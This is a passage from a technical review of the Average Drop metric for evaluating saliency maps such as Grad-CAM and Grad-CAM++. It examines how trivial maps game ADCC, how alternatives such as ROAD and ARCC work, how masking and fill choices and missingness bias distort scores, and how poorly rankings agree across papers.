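| VOC 2007, full map (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | 28.54% | 19.53% |
| VOC 2007, top 15% of pixels (*Integrated Grad-CAM*) | 49.47% | 60.63% |

On ImageNet, the advantage of Grad-CAM++ shrinks from 34 percentage points to about two. On VOC, it becomes a disadvantage of 11 points, and *Integrated Grad-CAM* also reported a lower drop for Grad-CAM (35.80%) than for Grad-CAM++ (41.77%) on ResNet-50. The experiments used different images and copies of the networks, so area may not account for all of the change. However, the change is what one would expect if much of the original advantage came from revealing more of the image.

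A budget also deals with Fake-CAM. With all but one of its weights tied, the 15% that it keeps would be an arbitrary selection.

The drawback is that no single budget suits every image. A distant bird may fill 3% of a photograph, so a map that covers it can also include four times that area of sky without exceeding the 15% limit. An elephant may fill 70%, so even a correct map has to leave out most of it. The budget can also decide which method wins, as the VOC results suggest, so if a paper reports only one budget, readers can't tell whether another would have reversed the ranking. Testing several budgets solves this but requires more runs, and with small enough steps it is nearly the same as the insertion test.

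Limiting the number of pixels doesn't limit their brightness, unless the evaluator also sets the kept weights to 1. If half of the pixels have a weight of 0.9 in one map and 0.2 in another, and the rest have a weight of 0, both maps meet a 50% budget, but their complexities are 45% and 10%. The only limit in the description of the Score-CAM test is on the number of positive pixels, so the maps may still have differed in brightness.

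### Charging for area

Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, let each map choose its own area and charge for it. The evaluator finds the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, cuts it out, stretches it to the network's input size and records the confidence p in the class. If a is the rectangle's share of the image, the score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

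Lower scores are better. The floor of 0.05 prevents very small rectangles from producing extreme scores. With natural logarithms, a rectangle that covers a quarter of the image and gives a confidence of 0.80 scores −1.16. The whole image with a confidence of 0.90 scores 0.11, so revealing everything no longer gives the best score.

Dabkowski and Gal cut out a rectangle because a mask can itself change what the network detects. They show a mask that barely changes how a photograph of a tabby cat looks to people but stops the network from recognising the cat. A plain rectangle cannot carry such a pattern, but the test then ignores everything about the map except the outer limits of its highlighted area. Two dogs in opposite corners require a rectangle that covers nearly the whole picture, and a stray bright spot at the edge can have the same effect. The test also requires a choice of how bright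 a pixel in the map must be to count as highlighted.

Another weakness is how the score trades area against confidence. Above the floor, the score equals log(a/p), so halving the area makes up for halving the confidence. A rectangle with half the image's area and a confidence of 0.45 scores 0.11, the same as the whole image at 0.90, although the network may prefer another class when it sees only the rectangle.

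*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) raises a different objection. If a dog's face is enough for the classification, the score rates a map of the entire dog worse than a map of the face. This objection does not work against a test for the smallest sufficient region, because the face is then the right answer, but it has more force if the map should show everything the network used. The paper instead measures the share of the map's weight that falls inside a hand-drawn box, which tests localisation.

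A penalty for area may also be too small to stop a flat map from scoring best. Zhang and colleagues list a "saliency metric" for which lower is better. They don't define it on their poster, but the name and direction fit the score of Dabkowski and Gal. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had the best value, 0.98, while the real methods ranged from 1.25 to 1.59. If this is the same metric, cropping to the rectangles around the real maps reduced the area too little to offset the loss of confidence.

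### ADCC

Poppi and colleagues combine Average Drop with two other measures, complexity and coherency, in a score called ADCC. Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the evaluator recomputes it for the masked image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled so that −1 becomes 0% and 1 becomes 100%. Two unrelated maps therefore have a coherency of about 50%.

Coherency is based on the idea that if a map removes only the useless parts of an image, it should not change when those parts are gone. But a high coherency is easy to get in other ways. Fake-CAM, for example, scores 100% on every network because its map never depends on the image.

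ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop, all written as fractions:

ADCC = 3 / (1 / coherency + 1 / (1 − complexity) + 1 / (1 − drop))

For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, coherency is 0.692, complexity is 0.1565 and the drop is 0.6642. Subtracting complexity and the drop from 1 gives the three parts of the score, 0.692, 0.8435 and 0.3358. Their reciprocals are 1.445, 1.186 and 2.978, which add up to 5.609, so the harmonic mean is 3 divided by 5.609, or 53.5%. The ordinary mean would be 62.4%. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the smallest part, 0.3358, which is small because the drop is large.

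Fake-CAM has an ADCC of only 0.01% for the same reason. Its map has one dark pixel among 50,176, so its value for 1 − complexity is about 0.00002.

ADCC also changes the ranking of the real methods. On both ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM ranks first despite having the largest drop. On ResNet-50, its drop is 20 percentage points larger than Grad-CAM++'s, but its ADCC score is 75.27%, close to Grad-CAM++'s 75.86%. Whether the new ranking is an improvement depends on how much a small map matters compared with a small loss of confidence. The formula gives its three parts equal weight, though faithfulness doesn't require this.

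The complexity penalty also lowers the scores of maps that cover a large area because the network used a large area. For example, a map could have a coherency of 1 and no drop, and give a weight of 1 to exactly the pixels that the network used. Its ADCC would be 96% if those pixels made up 10% of the image, but only 43% if they made up 80%.

The published ADCC figures match a harmonic mean of the dataset averages, although the paper writes the formula for a single image. Calculating ADCC for each image and then averaging gives the same result or a lower one. For two maps with perfect coherency, almost no complexity, and drops of 0% and 100%, the harmonic mean of the averages is 75%, while the average of the per-image scores is 50%.

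### HalfCAM

Domeniconi and colleagues found a trivial map that scores well on ADCC. HalfCAM gives every pixel a weight of 0.5, except for one pixel with a weight of 0 and another with a weight of 1. Those two pixels keep rescaling from changing the map. The masked image is the original at half brightness and contains no information about what the network used.

Its complexity is 0.5. If the two special pixels are always in the same places, the map for the masked image is identical to the first one and coherency is 1. The drop depends on how well the network copes with a darker picture. Assuming a drop of 10%, the three parts are 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and

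ADCC = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73

Grad-CAM++ has an ADCC of 0.76 on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so HalfCAM would look like a slightly weaker real method. The assumed drop doesn't need to be accurate for HalfCAM to score well, because it would beat Grad-CAM's ADCC of 0.535 on VGG-16 with any drop below about 62%.

Fake-CAM gets a low ADCC score because one of the three components is close to zero. HalfCAM avoids this because it has a mediocre score on complexity and good scores on the other two. A dimmer flat map might do better still. With a weight of 0.3 and an assumed drop of 20%, its ADCC would be 0.82, about the same as the best result for any real method on VGG-16.

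Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks, two of them convolutional (a ResNet and a VGG). Its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real explanation methods.

### Replacing Average Drop with ROAD

Their proposed solution, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but replaces 1 − Average Drop with a score called ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / (1 / coherency + 1 / (1 − complexity) + 1 / ROAD)

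ROAD, short for Remove And Debias, compares a run that removes the least important pixels first with one that removes the most important first. Both runs fill the gaps from the surrounding pixels. After removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, the evaluator subtracts the model's confidence in the second run from its confidence in the first, and ROAD is the average of the four differences. Suppose the confidences are 0.90, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60 in the first run, and 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 in the second. The differences are 0.40, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.55, so the ROAD score is 0.58.

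Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so both runs remove an arbitrary selection and the confidences should be similar. With a ROAD score of 0.05, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 20) = 0.13. In the same test on 1,000 images, Domeniconi and colleagues found that ROAD and ARCC gave low scores to HalfCAM, to a map of random weights and to a map of ones with a single zero.

The ROAD score also falls when a map highlights a blind region. If the map ranks useless pixels highest, the run that removes the highest-ranked pixels first leaves confidence high, so the difference between the two runs shrinks.

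ARCC retains complexity because ROAD alone would not detect the change to the power 1/8. The Grad-CAM++ map's ROAD score stayed at 0.71, but its ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. If coherency was close to 1 both times, complexity rose from about 17% to about 58%.

Because ARCC keeps the complexity term, it still penalises a correct map of a large region. The formula also breaks down when a map ranks the pixels worse than chance, because ROAD is then negative and a harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers. With a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, a ROAD score of −0.30 gives an ARCC of −9, while a slightly worse score of −0.35 gives 21, far above the intended maximum of 1. The printed definition has no rule for this, so an implementation needs one, such as counting negative ROAD scores as zero. ARCC is also slower to compute, because ROAD needs eight altered copies of each image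 where Average Drop needs one. Domeniconi and colleagues accept this in exchange for a score that is harder to game.

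## How masking the image affects the score

When an image is multiplied by an explanation map, a pixel with a low weight can keep most of its information. The network's confidence depends on what the masked image looks like as well as on what the map has hidden. Average Drop does not account for either effect. It assumes that the multiplication removes the unimportant pixels and does nothing else.

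### What a weight does to a pixel

A weight of 0.5 dims a pixel without hiding it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear have values 0.8 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The weight changes them to 0.4 and 0.2. Their difference is halved, but the first is still twice as bright as the second, so the outline of the ear and the texture of the fur remain visible. This is why HalfCAM could score about as well as real methods.

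Dimming can still lower confidence. In a simplified network without bias terms, halving every input value halves every logit. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" falls by about a quarter, from 84% to 63%. This happens even though doubling every pixel would restore the input exactly. Real networks have bias terms, so their response to dimming is less regular.

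### Black or the average colour

Before an image enters a network, software usually standardises each colour channel by subtracting the training set's mean for that channel and dividing by its standard deviation. The formula for Average Drop does not specify whether to multiply the image by the explanation map before or after this step.

For example, if a pixel has a red value of 0.9 in a dataset where red averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.225, standardising turns 0.9 into 2. The table shows what the network receives under each order, with the equivalent red value in brackets.

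| Weight | Map applied before standardising | Map applied after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0.9) | 2 (0.9) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0.45) | 1 (0.675) |
| 0 | −2 (0) | 0 (0.45) |

If the evaluator applies the map before normalising the image, a weight of 0 turns a pixel black. If the evaluator normalises first, a weight of 0 gives the pixel the dataset's average colour, and lower weights fade it towards that colour instead of darkening it. Pixels darker than the average therefore get lighter. For example, if the average red value is 0.45, a weight of 0.5 changes a red value of 0.09 to 0.27.

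For a pixel value x, an average μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight w, the two inputs are

before: (w · x − μ) / σ

after: w · (x − μ) / σ

Masking an image before normalization turns a pixel value x into (wx − μ) / σ, where w is the map's weight at that pixel and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used for normalization. Masking after normalization gives w(x − μ) / σ instead. The second value is larger by (1 − w) · μ / σ, which depends on the map but not on the photograph. Masking after normalization rather than before therefore adds a scaled, inverted copy of the map to the network's input.

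Papers use both kinds of fill. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) standardise their inputs and point out that replacing pixels with the dataset's average therefore sets them to 0. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the deletion test fills pixels with the average of the standardised input, while the ROAD test fills them in the original image and standardises afterwards.

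Black fill also cannot hide anything that is already black. Suppose a photograph shows a completely black cat on a white sofa, and a map gives the sofa a weight of 1 and the cat a weight of 0. Multiplying the image by this map before standardising leaves the image unchanged, so the drop is zero even though the map excludes the cat. Average-colour fill turns the cat grey, but its outline remains.

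### Soft and hard masks

Evaluators also differ in how they turn raw map values into weights. The table shows three ways of treating the same three pixels.

| Treatment | Raw value 4 | Raw value 3 | Raw value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest value | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the smallest value, then divide by the range | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keep the top third and hide the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

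The last pixel keeps half its brightness in the first row and disappears in the other two. Each row gives the classifier a different image, which generally produces a different score, even though no row reverses the order of the pixels.

A hard mask, as in the last row, also creates edges that were not in the photograph. On a plain wall with a value of 0.8, it drops the brightness from 0.8 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels. A soft map that fades out over 32 pixels, the width of one cell in a 7 × 7 grid, lowers it by only 0.025 per pixel. Filters in early layers respond to edges, so the hard mask may activate many that the wall alone would not. When *Integrated Grad-CAM* kept only the top 15% of pixels, Grad-CAM overtook Grad-CAM++. The sharper edges may have contributed to this reversal, as well as the smaller area.

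### Lost evidence and strange inputs

The classifier learned from whole photographs, and a masked image is unlike any of them. Its confidence may therefore fall because the map hid useful evidence or because the input is strange. Splitting the loss in two makes the problem clearer:

Y − O = (Y − R) + (R − O)

R is the confidence the network would have if it could ignore the hidden pixels. Y − R is the loss of evidence, which Average Drop should measure, and R − O is the distortion from masking. The evaluator can't observe R because a convolutional network needs a value at every position. If confidence falls from Y = 0.90 to O = 0.30, most of the fall could come from distortion (if R is 0.80) or from lost evidence (if R is 0.35).

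Masking can also make the drop misleadingly small. If a hard mask is shaped like a guitar, its outline may keep the model's confidence in "guitar" high even if the pixels inside it are of little use.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) warn in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* that a network may mistake zeroed pixels for an additional object. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, concludes that because masked images differ from the originals, Average Drop and related metrics fail to capture a model's true reasoning. This goes too far. Masking introduces an error of unknown size, but the score may still be informative if that error is small enough.

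### Retraining on masked images

Masking an image can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

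Hooker and colleagues built this into a test called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains five new networks on the result. A better map should make their accuracy fall further. The experiment covered 18 methods and three datasets, and needed 540 altered datasets. Three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) had seemed to find important pixels without retraining, but did no better than a random choice once the networks were retrained.

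Average Drop keeps the highlighted pixels, so it most resembles the version that Hooker and colleagues call Keep And Retrain, which hardly separated the methods. When they kept half of the pixels in ImageNet images, accuracy was between 69% and 73% for every method, including random choice. When they removed the highlighted half, accuracy ranged from 39% to about 72%.

The contrast is clear for SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of an image. Removing its top 90% of pixels reduced accuracy to 11.09%, compared with 63.53% for random removal. Keeping its top 10% gave 63.25%, no better than the 63.60% for a random tenth. A random tenth of the pixels is spread across the whole image, which is apparently enough for a network that has learned to use it. None of these methods produces the smooth blobs of a class activation map, so the figures don't apply directly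 to such maps, but they suggest that keeping useful pixels is an easy test to pass.

### What the outline of a mask reveals

Retraining introduces its own error because the new networks can learn from the shape of the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, which the evaluator then removes. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

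They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the filled image. With a fixed fill colour, the filled image makes the mask obvious, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the second. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains, the retrained network's accuracy then no longer measures how much information the masking removed.

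To see how much masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the masks alone. The masks showed which pixels a map had selected, but not their values. For one kind of map, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The fill used in ROAD makes masked pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. For example, if two direct and two diagonal neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the other four have 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.45. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages.

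Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, which means essentially no agreement. With the new fill, it was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary, as the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Testing one method without retraining took 33 seconds, while ROAR, which retrains the model, took over an hour.

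Average Drop involves no retraining, so the 80% figure does not estimate its error. An ordinary network cannot have learned which masks go with which class, but it can still respond to a mask that resembles something it was trained to recognize.

### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) reports such responses in ordinary networks. The researchers divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked some of them out. When half of the squares were removed at random, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares slightly resembles. The network's prediction often changed even when the least salient squares were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions had little to do with the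 picture.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. For comparison, they tested a vision transformer, ViT-S. It cuts an image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the evaluator can leave some out without replacing them. Leaving tokens out comes close to measuring R directly. When this was done, ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or changed to a related one.

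That comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal, but a further test separated them. Even with blacked-out squares, ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50, and leaving out the tokens reduced the bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise shows selected examples of masked images that transformers classify correctly without the missing tokens, while a ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong answers. These examples don't show how often this happens.

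Filling the missing squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to black. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but it leaves some of their content visible. The bias was also weaker with very large squares, which matters for Average Drop because a class activation map usually leaves a few large blobs rather than a grid of small squares.

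Missingness bias can make it impossible to tell a real explanation from a random one. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S by removing the squares that LIME had ranked highest. They used four sets of explanations: one from the network under test, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other type of network, and one random. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT-S, the network's own explanations clearly had the most effect. After they retrained the ResNet on images with half of the squares missing, its own explanations also had the most effect.

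Leaving out tokens is difficult to use as a fix for Average Drop because a token is either present or absent. The evaluator would have to turn the map into a hard mask of 16 × 16 squares and lose the weights between 0 and 1. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a simpler correction, a linear adjustment of the logits, which reduced the bias in its experiments. Some kinds of model may be harder to correct this way, according to the paper.

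### Newer ways of filling the gap

Recent tests confirm that the choice of fill matters, but have not produced an agreed solution. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) compared deleting pixels, blurring them and replacing them with the average colour, using convolutional networks and transformers. With all three methods, real maps were often hard to distinguish from random ones.

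The paper's alternative uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the highlighted region to match the network's second-ranked class, then checks whether the prediction switches. The repainted image looks more natural, but the outcome also depends on what the generator paints. This method would be awkward to adapt to Average Drop because the generator would have to fill in everything outside the highlighted region and might paint the missing object back in.

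To change the image as little as possible, Nieradzik and colleagues use an adversarial attack, which alters pixels slightly in a direction that lowers the model's confidence. But a model can still respond unusually to an image whose pixel values are close to the original's, as when the photograph of a dog and a cat was classified as "airliner".

*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports the mean Average Drop over three reference images: black, the average colour and a blurred copy. This makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but only separate scores for each would show whether a method keeps its advantage when the fill changes.

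Choosing a fill for the masked area is harder still in medicine, because a dark or empty area can be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried filling with the image's average value, with the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, and with a pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images. The results varied with the fill, and the researchers decided not to rely on such tests because nothing showed which fill to trust. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, adds that results also depend on the size of the altered regions and on whether the evaluator scores the predicted class or the true one.

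### Does the same masking make the comparison fair?

Masking can change how methods rank on Average Drop, even when a comparison uses the same masking rule for every method. If R − O were the same for every map, the distortion would raise all the scores and leave the ranking unchanged. But the same rule produces different images when the maps have different shapes, so R − O can differ between maps.

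Suppose the original score is 0.90. One map is small with sharp edges, and the other is broad and soft.

| Map | R | Masked score O | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, sharp | 0.80 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Broad, soft | 0.70 | 0.65 | 28% |

The small map preserves more of the evidence, but the broad one gets the better score because its masked image disturbs the network less.

Removal tests have a similar bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model's decisions. It still often improved the ROAR scores. They traced this effect to a bias towards blurry masks and found the same pattern with ROAD. Both tests differ from Average Drop, but they show that applying the same masking rule to every map does not guarantee a fair comparison.

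The reply is reasonable when comparing two versions of one method whose maps have similar size, brightness and smoothness. It is weak when comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, because their maps differ in brightness, and weaker still when comparing either with a method that marks scattered pixels.

### Testing the right network

A second reply is that Average Drop tests the network the map is supposed to explain, whereas ROAR tests retrained networks, which may rely on other features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too.

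"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" uses synthetic data to show why retraining matters. The data had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and the example ranked the other 12 as the most important. Removing those 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a simple linear model that was not retrained. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be removed. The paper considers this a success for ROAR because it exposed a bad ranking.

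But all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four informative ones, so the original model may have depended on those 12. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but that doesn't show which features the original model used.

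This is a good reason to prefer Average Drop to ROAR, but it doesn't apply to the other alternatives. ROAD and token removal both keep the original network, and the linear correction changes only its output. Testing the original network also doesn't ensure that its response to a strange image reliably measures lost evidence.

A control can show how much of a score comes from the mask. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same amount. For Average Drop, the evaluator could flip each map horizontally and repeat the test. The flipped map has the same area, brightness and sharpness, but usually marks the wrong place. If the drop is 30% with the real map and 75% with the flipped one, position clearly matters. If the drops are 30% and 33%, the score depends little on which region the map highlights, unless the object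 is in the middle of the image, where flipping hardly moves the highlighted region.

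## Whether the scores agree between papers and with known answers

The Average Drop scores reported for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ too much between papers for the metric to be measuring a fixed property of either method.

### Four published comparisons

The table compares the original ImageNet result with three later ones. One is from *Abs-CAM* (Zeng, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a variant of Grad-CAM that uses the absolute values of the gradients.

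| Paper | Network | Images | Mask | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | VGG-16 | 50,000 | whole map | 46.56% | 36.84% |
| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 50,000 | whole map | 66.42% | 32.88% |
| Zeng and colleagues | VGG-16 | 500 | top half of the pixels | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| *Cluster-CAM* | AlexNet or VGG-16 | 50,000 | whole map, gains not clipped | 17.94% | 18.44% |

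Grad-CAM++ has a better Average Drop score than Grad-CAM by about 10 percentage points in the original study and by 34 in the study by Poppi and colleagues. The two methods score almost the same in *Abs-CAM*, and Grad-CAM is better by half a percentage point in *Cluster-CAM*.

The mask probably explains much of the near-tie in *Abs-CAM*. Zeng and colleagues kept the same number of pixels for every map, so Grad-CAM++ could not score better by revealing a larger area. The Score-CAM paper found a similarly small gap with the same limit on pixels. Zeng and colleagues also tested only 500 images. If the difference between the two methods' drops has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across images, the average difference has a standard error of 20/√500, or about 0.9 points. A gap of 0.7 points would then be too small to rank the methods.

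*Cluster-CAM* may reverse the order because its formula doesn't replace gains in confidence with zero. Confidence rose on 19.15% of the images with Grad-CAM and on 19.75% with Grad-CAM++. If those rises averaged 24% of the original score for Grad-CAM and 20% for Grad-CAM++, replacing them with zero would give scores of 22.5% and 22.4%, putting Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead again.

Clipping can't easily explain why both scores are so low. To bring Grad-CAM's score down from the original 46.56% to 17.94%, the rises in confidence would have to average about 150% of the original confidence, as when it goes from 0.30 to 0.75. A different network is a more likely reason. The paper uses both VGG-16 and AlexNet and doesn't state which one produced the scores. Its table of the computation each method needs lists 256 runs per image for Score-CAM, which runs the network once for each feature map. AlexNet's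 last convolutional layer has 256 feature maps and VGG-16's has 512, so the table is probably for AlexNet, and the scores may be too.

The hardest difference to explain is between the two studies that used VGG-16 and 50,000 images. Compared with the original study, Poppi and colleagues report a drop that is 20 percentage points higher for Grad-CAM but 4 points lower for Grad-CAM++. A fill colour that disrupted the network more, or a copy of the network that was more sensitive to masking, would probably have raised both drops, so neither seems to explain why one is higher and the other lower.

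Other results suggest that the Grad-CAM maps themselves differ between papers. On ResNet-50, the Average Drop for Grad-CAM++ is almost the same in Poppi and colleagues' paper (12.82%) as in *Opti-CAM* (12.9%), but the figures for Grad-CAM are very different (32.99% and 12.2%). On VGG-16, Jung and Oh's 28.99% for Grad-CAM++ is fairly close to the other two results with whole maps, but their 32.07% for Grad-CAM is less than half of the 66.42% that Poppi and colleagues found.

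One possible cause is software that computes Grad-CAM's gradients from the softmax output, which can darken the maps. Poppi and colleagues used the last convolutional layer and standardised the images with the training set's mean and standard deviation. But they don't specify whether they computed the gradients from the logits or the softmax output, or whether they masked the images before standardising them, so the cause is uncertain. Copying Grad-CAM's score from an older paper is risky, since a new method could appear to beat it by 30 points only because the code is different.

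### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues measured how well the images within one test agree on the ranking of methods, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing. Each image acts as a rater that ranks the explanation methods by their scores, and

α = 1 − D(o) / D(e)

D(o) is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D(e) is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if all images give the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

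For two methods, alpha can be calculated from Win %, the share of images on which one method beats the other. If a method wins on a share p of a large set of images, the methods rank differently on two randomly chosen images with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance. Alpha is therefore (2p − 1)².

In the original study, Grad-CAM++ won on 70.72% of the ImageNet images, which gives an alpha of 0.17. On VOC 2007, alpha is about 0.05. An alpha of 0.65 would require one method to win on about 90% of the images. (The exact values for Average Drop would differ slightly, because two maps that both raise the confidence tie at a drop of zero.)

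These low values mean that the average ranking is a poor guide to how the methods will rank on a new image. They don't prove that Average Drop is faulty, because Grad-CAM may really produce the better map for nearly three images in ten, in which case a perfect metric would also have a low alpha.

Tomsett and colleagues tested two metrics other than Average Drop on one convolutional network, which had 86% accuracy on the small images of CIFAR-10. The first metric, the area over the perturbation curve, resembles the deletion test. It replaces up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels in order of importance and averages the fall in confidence. The second, faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' weights with the resulting changes in confidence. The maps came from four methods that give each pixel its own weight, and an edge detector served as a baseline.

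Over 10,000 test images, the highest alpha was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had made the rankings look more consistent because it ranked low on most images. Filling with random colours instead of the average colour lowered alpha further, to 0.13. Alpha never exceeded 0.18 for the faithfulness metric.

The order of removal also mattered. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector got the best score, although it has no access to the network. The two metrics also agreed poorly. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method.

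These figures don't transfer directly to Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted pixels and can change almost the whole image at once. Researchers also usually apply Average Drop to smooth maps, which Tomsett and colleagues did not test. They present their results as an example of how such metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, nevertheless cite that study for the claim that such metrics "provide no insight" into explanation methods, which is a stronger claim than the study's evidence supports. Their own experiment is more relevant here because its eight metrics include Average Drop and Average Drop in Deletion. They ranked 12 explanation methods on five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft, colonoscopies and human embryos, using between 100 and 200 images from each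 dataset.

Gomez and Mouchère tested whether training the network differently would make the rankings more consistent. They trained ResNet-50 in eight ways. They trained some versions on masked images, including images multiplied by a map, as in Average Drop. For some they used images with small changes designed to mislead the network, and for some a training objective that discourages overconfidence. They report that these changes can significantly improve alpha, depending on the metric, the dataset and the explanation methods.

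This fits the view that some of the disagreement comes from the network's response to unfamiliar inputs. But the remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

### Agreement across networks and datasets

Nieradzik and colleagues tested whether rankings hold across networks and datasets. They ranked 16 kinds of map for 15 combinations of three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks. Two of the 16, a random map and the output of an edge detector, were baselines that should do badly.

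They compared the 15 rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of t agree on the order of a fraction (1 + t)/2 of all pairs of methods.

| Metric | Average tau | Rankings with the random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.24 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion into a black image | 0.35 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 0.43 | 12 of 15 |
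| Nieradzik and colleagues' own metric | 0.47 | 15 of 15 |

Even at the highest tau, two rankings order only about 73% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The random map also had a slightly better average Deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.302 against 0.310 (lower is better).

Nieradzik and colleagues criticise Average Drop but didn't include it in these tests. They argue that it must be as unreliable as deletion because both can black out much of the image. This is plausible, but their own results show that tests which do this can differ in reliability. Insertion into a black image also starts with most of the image blacked out, yet it ranked the random map last far more often than deletion did.

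Their own metric may also be biased. It uses an adversarial attack that relies on gradients at the pixels, as do SmoothGrad and plain gradients, the methods that did best across all three datasets.

A metric can also rank methods consistently but wrongly. Poppi and colleagues tested four real methods on all six of their networks, and Average Drop ranks these methods in the same order on five of them. On the other network, only Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ change places. The average tau between pairs of rankings is 0.89. Adding Fake-CAM, a dummy map that reveals almost the whole image, raises the average to 0.93 because Average Drop ranks it first on every network.

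Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, partly because those evaluations rely on implicit assumptions. Average Drop relies on the assumption that a network treats a masked image much like a normal one. But their abstract criticizes existing evaluations in general and doesn't single out Average Drop, so it is weak evidence about this metric.

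### Images with a known answer

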